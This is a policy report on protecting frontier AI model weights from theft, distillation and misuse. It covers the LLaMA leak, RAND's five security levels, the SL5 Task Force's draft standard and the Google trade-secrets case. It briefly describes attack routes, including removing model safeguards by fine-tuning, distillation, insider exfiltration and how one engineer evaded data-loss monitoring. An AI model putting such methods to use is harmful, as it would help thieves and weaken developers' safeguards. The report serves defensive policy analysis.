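# Government Collaboration and Security Norms Among AI Developers Against Model Leakage and Misuse

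## How AI models leak, how they are misused, and why developers might cooperate

Model leakage occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or much of its ability, escapes the control of the company that developed it. Misuse is harmful use of a model by people, whether through the company's own service or a leaked copy. Both matter more as models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

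Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investors, but a theft from any one of them could harm the others. Since 2023, they and several governments have tried to prevent leakage and misuse through a patchwork of security standards, threat information sharing, government testing, restricted releases, voluntary promises and some laws. How much these measures can achieve depends a good deal on what there is to steal.

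### Model weights

A trained language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight security later work builds on, put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes, so a few ordinary hard drives could hold one.

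Stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and research. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but that is a much smaller secret that many more employees have to know, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

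A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password. Theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it, and every copy can be copied again. According to Bengio and colleagues, once weights are public, hosting sites can delete the copies they find, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the file or finds it elsewhere still has a working model. The developer also cannot fix flaws in leaked copies, even those it could fix for all its customers in an afternoon.

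### Four routes of leakage

In the most familiar kind of leak, outside hackers break into a developer's network, or a data centre it rents, and copy the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights this way as of December 2025, although intruders had got into Microsoft's email systems. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since a careful thief leaves few traces and a victim has little reason to disclose the loss. Developers' defences are not strong enough to explain the absence of known thefts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not hackers working for a capable state.

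An insider with authorised access, such as an engineer, can copy files for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign government. RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures was largely aimed at this threat. It included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Frontier developers had not yet done these things comprehensively. Insiders also have know-how, which is harder to protect than files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Employees can reveal such techniques without ill intent, in a conference talk or a conversation over dinner.

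A model can also leak when its developer shares the weights with researchers or business partners under conditions and one recipient passes them on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral.

Finally, a copier can use distillation to imitate a model without taking its files. The copier asks the model many questions through its ordinary service and trains another model on the answers. The imitation has some of the original's ability and costs a fraction as much. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Securing the weights better doesn't prevent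 distillation, because the copier only needs a customer's access.

### From leakage to misuse

When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and comes out, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A copy on someone else's machines keeps only the trained refusals, which a little further training on harmful examples, known as fine-tuning, can undo. Bengio and colleagues report that defences against such tampering exist, but that researchers have still disabled safeguards this way.

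The harm from stolen weights can extend beyond the first thief's own use of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, raises the possibility that whoever obtains the weights removes the safeguards and distributes the unrestricted version widely. Attackers can also study a model whose weights they have to find weaknesses in similar models that they can reach only through a service. A thief also lacks most of a legitimate company's reasons for caution, having no brand to protect and no customers or regulators to answer to.

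This argument has limits. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past the safeguards of current models at a high rate, so misuse does not require a leak. Many people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to alter it. The added risk from a leak depends mostly on how much more capable the leaked model is than those anyone can already download lawfully, and for an unexceptional model it may be very small. RAND accordingly left open which models deserve protection. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, would protect only models whose abilities favour the attacker in fields such as hacking and biotechnology, and would have the government encourage open publication of the rest.

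### The LLaMA leak of 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters (here, weights). Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study them. It offered the models under a noncommercial licence and said it would decide case by case whether to give access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

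The restriction held for a week. On Friday 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's public code page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the company had ended up with the worst of both, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

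Meta tried to get copies taken down. On 20 March its agent sent the code-hosting site GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), a copyright complaint about one repository. GitHub applied the complaint to that repository and everything copied from it, 403 repositories in all. This was efficient for a takedown, but it made little difference because GitHub had no control over the copies on BitTorrent.

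In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate's subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, responded to LLaMA's spread with a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) giving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nine days to answer nine questions. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what technical safeguards it had set against onward sharing, whether it had tracked where the model went, and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own systems instead of giving them the weights. They wrote that Meta should have foreseen the spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They also wrote that LLaMA would produce a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT would refuse.

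The senators could document only mild misuse. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating service Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on the model after it gave false and troubling answers. LLaMA was probably not capable enough to do grave damage, so the episode is poor evidence about what would follow a leak of a much stronger model. It is better evidence about how well developers can control model weights, because a licence and an application form prevented a leak for seven days, and the copyright complaint came more than two weeks after the leak.

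The senators could not penalize Meta, and the company did not change course. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, while experts in the open-source community saw the letter as a threat to their work. That summer Meta released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for commercial use as well as research.

### Why a firm left alone protects too little

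Meta bore little of whatever harm the leak did to others. The problem is general, because a developer deciding how much to spend on security has much less reason to count other people's losses from a theft than its own.

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a security programme costs a developer $500 million and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business. It would cost everyone else $20 billion, through cyberattacks, fraud and the loss of a national lead in technology. The programme removes 8 percentage points of risk, so its expected value is:

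- to the developer, 0.08 × $2 billion = $160 million;
- to everyone else, 0.08 × $20 billion = $1.6 billion;
- to society as a whole, $1.76 billion.

The developer declines to spend $500 million because it would gain only $160 million in return. Society would have gained $1.76 billion from the same spending, or $1.26 billion after subtracting the cost.

Nobody has good estimates of the true figures. But the developer would refuse whatever the loss to others, even if it were ten times the $20 billion. A subsidy of more than $340 million would change its mind, as would a legal duty to pay for somewhat over a fifth of the harm to others. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds the company's assets, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, made a more extreme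 version of this point, that developers stand to collect the profits of very powerful AI, but nobody would be in a position to hold them liable after a large enough catastrophe.

How much the programme reduces the wider harm also depends on other developers. Suppose that five developers hold models of about equal ability, that each runs an independent 10% risk of theft, and that the theft of any one model is enough to cause the wider harm. The chance of at least one theft is about 41%. If a single developer buys the programme, the chance falls only to about 36%. If all five buy it, the chance falls to just under 10%. A careful company therefore does rather little to reduce the overall risk by acting alone, and has good reason to care what its rivals do.

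Competition can also put a developer that acts alone at a disadvantage. The Institute for Progress calls the industry's low spending on security a "clear market failure" because a developer that diverts enough money and staff to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that do not.

Markets do give developers some incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to firms which build products on its model. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the developer's investment in safety. This seems right for harms that affect customers. Market incentives probably help much less with theft, because most victims of an attack with stolen weights are not the developer's customers and cannot reward it for better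 security.

### What governments and rivals can add

Developers cannot buy some of what they lack, and intelligence is the clearest example. Security agencies learn which foreign groups are targeting which companies and how, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers do not have the same access to such classified information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House, recommends classified briefings for AI developers and a pilot scheme for sharing threat information, modeled on one already serving the energy sector.

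Governments also have money and the legal power to prosecute thieves, vet staff and set binding rules. The Institute for Progress proposes a bargain in which the federal government speeds up permits and financing for large data centres and requires strong security in return, so that protection becomes "a sensible commercial decision". Public money matters most for defending against the most capable attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from them, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. It doubted that companies would start on them unprompted.

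Testing whether a model gives real help towards a nuclear or biological weapon can also require a classified setting, because the tester needs to know what real help would look like, and much of that knowledge is secret. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites the example of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

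Rivals have less to offer one another, but they can help quickly. A company that detects an attack can warn the others before the same attacker reaches them, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. If common standards require every developer to meet the same level of protection, none falls behind in the race by paying for it, and customers and governments can tell what a promise of "strong security" means.

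Several obstacles make cooperation difficult. Competition makes companies reluctant to reveal anything about their models' abilities or their own weak points. A company can also profit from its rivals' warnings and spending while contributing nothing. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and cautious lawyers may advise against exchanges that the law would allow. Governments are limited in what they can share, because a useful warning may expose the source or method behind it. Companies, in turn, suspect that what they tell the government in confidence will lead to regulation or bad publicity. Compliance is also difficult to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's security is as good as it claims, and a detailed public account of its defences would help attackers.

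## A shared scale for protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels

Before 2024, AI developers had no agreed way to describe how well they protected their model weights. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Such frameworks promised stronger precautions for more dangerous models, but RAND found that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop. Developers and their critics have since used these terms, including people who disagree about which level developers need to reach.

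### How RAND built the scale

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The others included security specialists from government and the wider industry, and two experts on insider threats. Developers therefore had a large influence on the scale used to judge them. This may have made the scale less demanding, though few people outside these companies know how they store and use their weights.

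The team sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and time, then listed possible routes for stealing weights. It kept a route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 meant a single operation had at most a 20% chance of success against an ordinary technology company with basic protection, and a score of 5 meant more than 80%.

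RAND generally used these scores to place each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route the defence blocks. Bribing an employee, for example, scored 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for criminal syndicates and ordinary state operations, and 5 for the best-funded state operations, so protection against bribery starts at SL3. Training an agent and getting that person hired scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that no system relied on a single barrier.

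A score of 1 still leaves some risk. If an attack has a 10% chance of success and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND acknowledged that repeated attempts raise the odds of success, but each of its scores covers a single operation.

The scale is also less certain towards the top. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do, and about the defences at SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed considerably about what states could do. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable governments. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. If they are right, outsiders can't settle the disagreement from published cases, and the upper levels have to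 rest partly on testimony that outsiders can't check.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND grouped its 38 routes into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, through known software flaws or "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed (four routes);
- stealing or abusing passwords and other credentials (four);
- breaking the access control system itself, for instance through a deliberate backdoor (four);
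- going round the main defences, perhaps by finding a less secure copy of the weights (three);
- attacks particular to AI, including distillation and corrupted machine-learning software (five);
- reaching data or networks that seem out of reach, by wiretaps, by getting into a network with no outside connection, or by reading the signals that equipment gives off (three);
- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover (seven);
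- attacks through suppliers (three);
- work on people, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job (five).

Most of these attacks have happened somewhere. The attackers who breached the password company LastPass started from a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, though the software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million Target customers through the American retailer's heating and air-conditioning system. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it plugs into.

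Defending against one route of attack does not protect the weights against the others. A developer could spend heavily on finding software flaws and still lose its weights to a bribed technician or through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. For the same reason, a developer that has adopted nine-tenths of the measures for a level may still be far from having that level of protection.

### Five attackers and five levels

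The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for each class of attacker. The table lists only a small selection of the measures for each level, and every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People, time and budget | Some characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, multifactor sign-in |
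| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, penetration tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (an insider has fewer resources but better access) | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two approvals for sensitive code changes, an insider-threat programme |
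| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while chips are using them, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, armed guards, no one ever alone with the system |

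SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practices that any serious technology company might follow. The hard part at SL2 is applying them everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL3, the developer must assume the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's account or an unknown software flaw. The developer therefore needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. Testers attack each layer separately and count the whole system as failed if any layer fails.

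SL4 requires the company to change how it works. At the most critical points, the developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware and must build its protections into specialised equipment. The security team gets a veto over decisions about products and working conditions. SL5 requires more than any company could buy in 2024. It is also defined more cautiously. A system at the lower levels "can likely" stop its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

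### How one measure tightens: copies and exits

Moving up the scale involves tighter control over copies of the weights and over the routes by which data can leave. At SL1 a developer encrypts the weights and logs who opens them, but does not limit the number of copies. At SL2 it keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. Researchers may still make unrecorded copies, so the developer either blocks copies that break the storage rules or regularly searches its network for them.

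At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees can no longer copy them on their own. RAND suggested that only 20 people should be able to copy the full weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each copy. Researchers work either through interfaces that hide the weights or limit how much data can come out, or in a sealed room with no outside connections.

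Limiting how much data can leave works because model weights are so large. In RAND's example, each approved researcher has an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model.

But RAND's example allowed for 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could copy all the weights in 20 months. The thief may also get a usable model by recording each weight less precisely or by taking only part of the file. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would cut the 20 months to two. Using all 50 allowances in full would also exceed another limit RAND suggested for such interfaces, which was to keep total outflow below 1% of the weights a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the number of accounts matters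 as much as the allowance for each.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for instance through a cable that cannot carry more data. The limit also covers every connection out of the protected installation, including the answers that customers receive. RAND suggested capping outgoing data at about 5% of the size of the weights per year and called for more research on the figure. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (perhaps 250 English words) a second. A busy commercial service would need many separate installations to stay within the cap, which helps to explain why the experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

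At SL5 the weights sit on an isolated network or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but have no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. Data leaves the isolated network only rarely, on small storage media, after several people have reviewed it. RAND's benchmark caps these transfers at 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate a 1-terabyte model could still be copied out in 20 months, so for a model of that size the review provides more protection than the cap.

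### From a vocabulary to a norm

RAND meant its levels to help people judge what protection a given set of measures would probably provide, not to be a standard for companies to comply with. They still fitted easily into developers' safety frameworks, which already had a similar structure, in which a company first decides what dangerous ability a model has and then looks up the precautions that ability requires. Anthropic calls its tiers AI safety levels. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) explains that an AI safety level concerns the abilities that should trigger a given degree of control, whereas a security level concerns the protection needed against a given attacker. A framework needs both, and RAND supplied a common measure for security levels.

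Developers have used the scale unevenly. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo was unimpressed by companies' security commitments. For models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. By Nevo's account, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

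A published level at least lets outsiders see when a promise is weak. Anyone can look up SL2 and find that it does not cover a dishonest employee, which would be hard to discover from a promise of "robust" security. But a shared scale does not by itself make developers choose a higher level, and Google DeepMind could use the scale and still choose a low one.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has started to work out what SL5, the highest level, would take. It brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists, data centre operators and chip providers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes the group's aim as ensuring that American developers would be able to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. The institute thought that, without a special effort,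 AI would probably be automating AI research before anyone reached SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, appeared in March 2026 and targets 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on things like buildings and chips because they take years to arrange. The draft is written as additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already follow.

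In the draft's design, a developer trains and uses its models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and approved code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop the weights from leaving even if other defences failed. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with double-doored entrances, no windows where possible, no wireless devices and shielding against stray radio signals. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

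This design is mainly for a company's internal work. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a developer close to automating its own research, for which using the model internally might be worth more than selling access to it. The internal focus avoids much of the difficulty RAND had with SL5, since an isolated network does not have to serve millions of customers, but it also makes the design less useful for a model the developer wants to sell.

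Several problems remain unsolved. Current AI chips do not meet the requirements, and their makers generally do not design against physical attacks. Training one model across several sites may be impossible if large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks. Any document or dataset that enters the network could contain material designed to corrupt a model, and no one has a reliable way to detect it. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without the government's involvement.

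Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer appear in the acknowledgements, which state that inclusion does not imply endorsement. According to MATS, a research training programme where the task force's leader, Lisa Thiergart, is a mentor, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The companies' involvement shows real interest, though helping to design an option requires far less of them than using it.

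### Which level developers have reached

Outside estimates put the leading developers around SL3. In a February 2024 talk, Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then led the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. The 2026 Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These estimates suggest only modest progress over two years, but they come from different people using different evidence, and each level is so broad that a company could improve a great deal within SL2 without reaching SL3.

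Other outside accounts are no more favourable. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. That finding concerns sabotage more than theft and cannot be translated into a security level. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5.

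Google DeepMind's commitment to SL2 covered a future model, so it did not show how well the company protected its existing ones. If Ladish's guess was right, most developers had already passed SL2 a year or more before Nevo criticised that commitment, and meeting the commitment would have required little new work. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems by intruders looking for details of model design.

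Staffing gives a rough check on how much companies are investing in security. By Ladish's account, Anthropic went from two part-time security staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and planned to double that number soon. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is two dozen security staff or 5% of all employees, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it is about 100. By this measure, Anthropic was probably near SL3 and rising, which fits the other estimates. Staff numbers don't show whether a company has the isolation and special hardware that SL4 requires.

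### Who should reach the top level, and who should pay

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that companies have some reason to protect their weights. Ladish thought this incentive was enough to get most of them to SL3 and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he stressed that the figure was not well calibrated. Even if it is several times too high, companies would still under-invest in security.

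Companies need government help with more than money, because they cannot run the background checks behind a government security clearance and have little experience of how foreign intelligence services operate. The most ambitious plan, Nevo's for IFP, starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models without training them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centres and operate them in partnership with companies. US intelligence and military agencies would attack the systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins, to find weaknesses before an enemy did.

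Others want the government to take charge without necessarily building so much. Arnold, a political scientist, would leave low-risk models alone and reserve the strictest treatment for the most dangerous ones. Their developers would work in data centres audited by the government, their staff would need security clearances, and their methods would be kept secret by law. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a cheaper start: a small pilot for running models securely, to find out whether advanced measures are feasible and what they cost. Since nobody has a good estimate of either, this seems the most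 useful first step.

Arnold attributes the opposing view to AI companies and their lobbyists, policymakers who put innovation first, and some conservatives. They argue that heavy regulation is unnecessary because companies already want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese domination. They think the United States will do better by innovating quickly and using export controls to slow China down. Their claim about incentives is probably right for the cheaper measures and for attackers such as criminal gangs, whose thefts would hurt the company directly. It is less convincing for SL5, which costs much more and where the most serious losses fall on the country as a whole.

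Their worry about speed is better founded. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Problems begin even at SL3, because popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside gives users full access to the weights. Some safety research would therefore suffer. The task force's draft would ban interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so researchers could not simply try something and look at the result.

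How much delay is worth accepting for better security depends on what a thief would gain. IAPS put China's AI sector roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If stolen weights mainly let a rival catch up, security that slowed American developers by a similar amount would give up most of the lead it protected, and a narrower lead would justify less delay. But weights stolen by a state could also spread further or help with attacks on American systems, and both would matter even if that state's own research were only a week behind.

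Federal agencies have expertise that companies lack, but their involvement does not guarantee secrecy either. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers stole its plans by starting with less secure contractors, although the government had strong reasons to protect them. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including intimate details that people disclose when applying for security clearances.

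IFP and the task force both try to avoid the dispute over speed by developing the tools for SL5 now and leaving the decision to use them for later. This makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years to produce and do not slow research while they are being built. But it does not settle who decides when to switch SL5 on. Waiting is also risky, because a thief who copies the weights before then keeps them afterwards.

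### The national laboratories as a target

The Department of Energy's national laboratories are an obvious source of any government help with security. They already have guarded sites, cleared staff and powerful computers, and they work with AI companies. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Congress has allocated the department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry.

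CSIS warns that such partnerships could also create new targets. The laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but related work such as data preparation, scientific modelling and collaboration with outside companies often takes place on less restricted systems. A hacker who broke into those systems for a company's AI secrets might also obtain information related to nuclear weapons. Each new partner adds another way in, because an attacker who finds the laboratory too difficult to breach can try the company or its cloud provider.

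American officials who discovered spies in these systems might also mistake an attempt at commercial theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal, and respond much more forcefully than they otherwise would. CSIS notes that this prospect could deter some attackers, and that the partnerships bring benefits, including AI that helps to find faults in the nuclear stockpile and detect intrusions. It recommends keeping the partnerships, designing security into them from the start, and holding the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The warning is a good reason not to mix commercial AI and weapons-related work on loosely protected shared systems, but a much weaker objection to a purpose-built secure data centre, which the government could put somewhere else.

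## Spies and insiders: the Google trade-secrets case and counterintelligence help

Limits on outgoing data protect model weights much better than they protect designs and methods, because an employee can carry designs out in ordinary documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in under a year, which together would probably have fit on a memory stick. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and the court papers give an unusually detailed account of an insider theft at a leading AI company.

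### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains its AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets he took into seven categories. Three concern the AI chips Google designs, called tensor processing units: their internal specifications, the machines that combine them and the software that manages them. Two concern Google's machines and software for the graphics processing units it buys from another company. The last two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

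None of the seven categories includes model weights. Someone with these documents would have known a lot about building a computer to train large models, but would still have needed chips, data and a lot of money to train one. The secrets still had commercial value. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

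The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files at more than 500 and charged Ding only with theft. A year later, prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files and added charges of economic espionage. The jury had to decide about only a little over 100 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

### Nineteen months to detection

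According to the Department of Justice, Google logged file transfers, ran a system to detect data leaving its network, and limited the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Its security team received an alert if someone's account and entrance badge appeared to be in different places. But Ding's job gave him authorised access, so the limits on access did not stop him.

Getting past the monitoring took no special skill. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because copied text was harder to recognise than the original files.

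The uploads began on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, for roughly $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, but he did not tell Google about either company.

Google first caught Ding after he uploaded more files to a second account on 2 December 2023, while in China. On 8 December, he told a company investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted every copy.

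Google apparently did not check Ding's earlier transfers at this point. It checked them on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing. Google then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

More than 19 months had passed since the first upload, although Google had records of the transfers. Google's inaction during the first 18 months is fairly easy to understand, because a large company cannot investigate every odd transfer. Its inaction in the three weeks after 8 December is harder to excuse, because it already had a reason to check this employee's history but accepted his word. In those weeks he resigned and booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer,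 according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Copying terabytes of model weights would probably set off an alarm sooner, so 19 months is a poor estimate of how long weight theft would go unnoticed. The delay is a more useful warning about research methods and chip designs, because transferring them out of the company looks like everyday work.

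The response was much faster once Google understood what had happened. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Google "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. A week later they used a second warrant to search his accounts, where they found the files. Google could lock his laptop and send staff to collect it, but had no power to search his home.

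### Theft without proof of espionage

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, according to Reuters, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

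The charges covered thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but much of the evidence of a link to the state came from later in 2023. In November Ding circulated a presentation citing Chinese policies on AI, and in December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. He may therefore have taken the files for a business and looked for official support only afterwards.

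Ding's lawyers argued that he had copied personal notes to remember his work, and that planning a company while still employed was common in Silicon Valley. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. But a Zhisuan document from November 2023 said that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

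The record fits a dishonest employee with business ambitions better than a trained agent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained agent with the same access would probably have been harder to catch.

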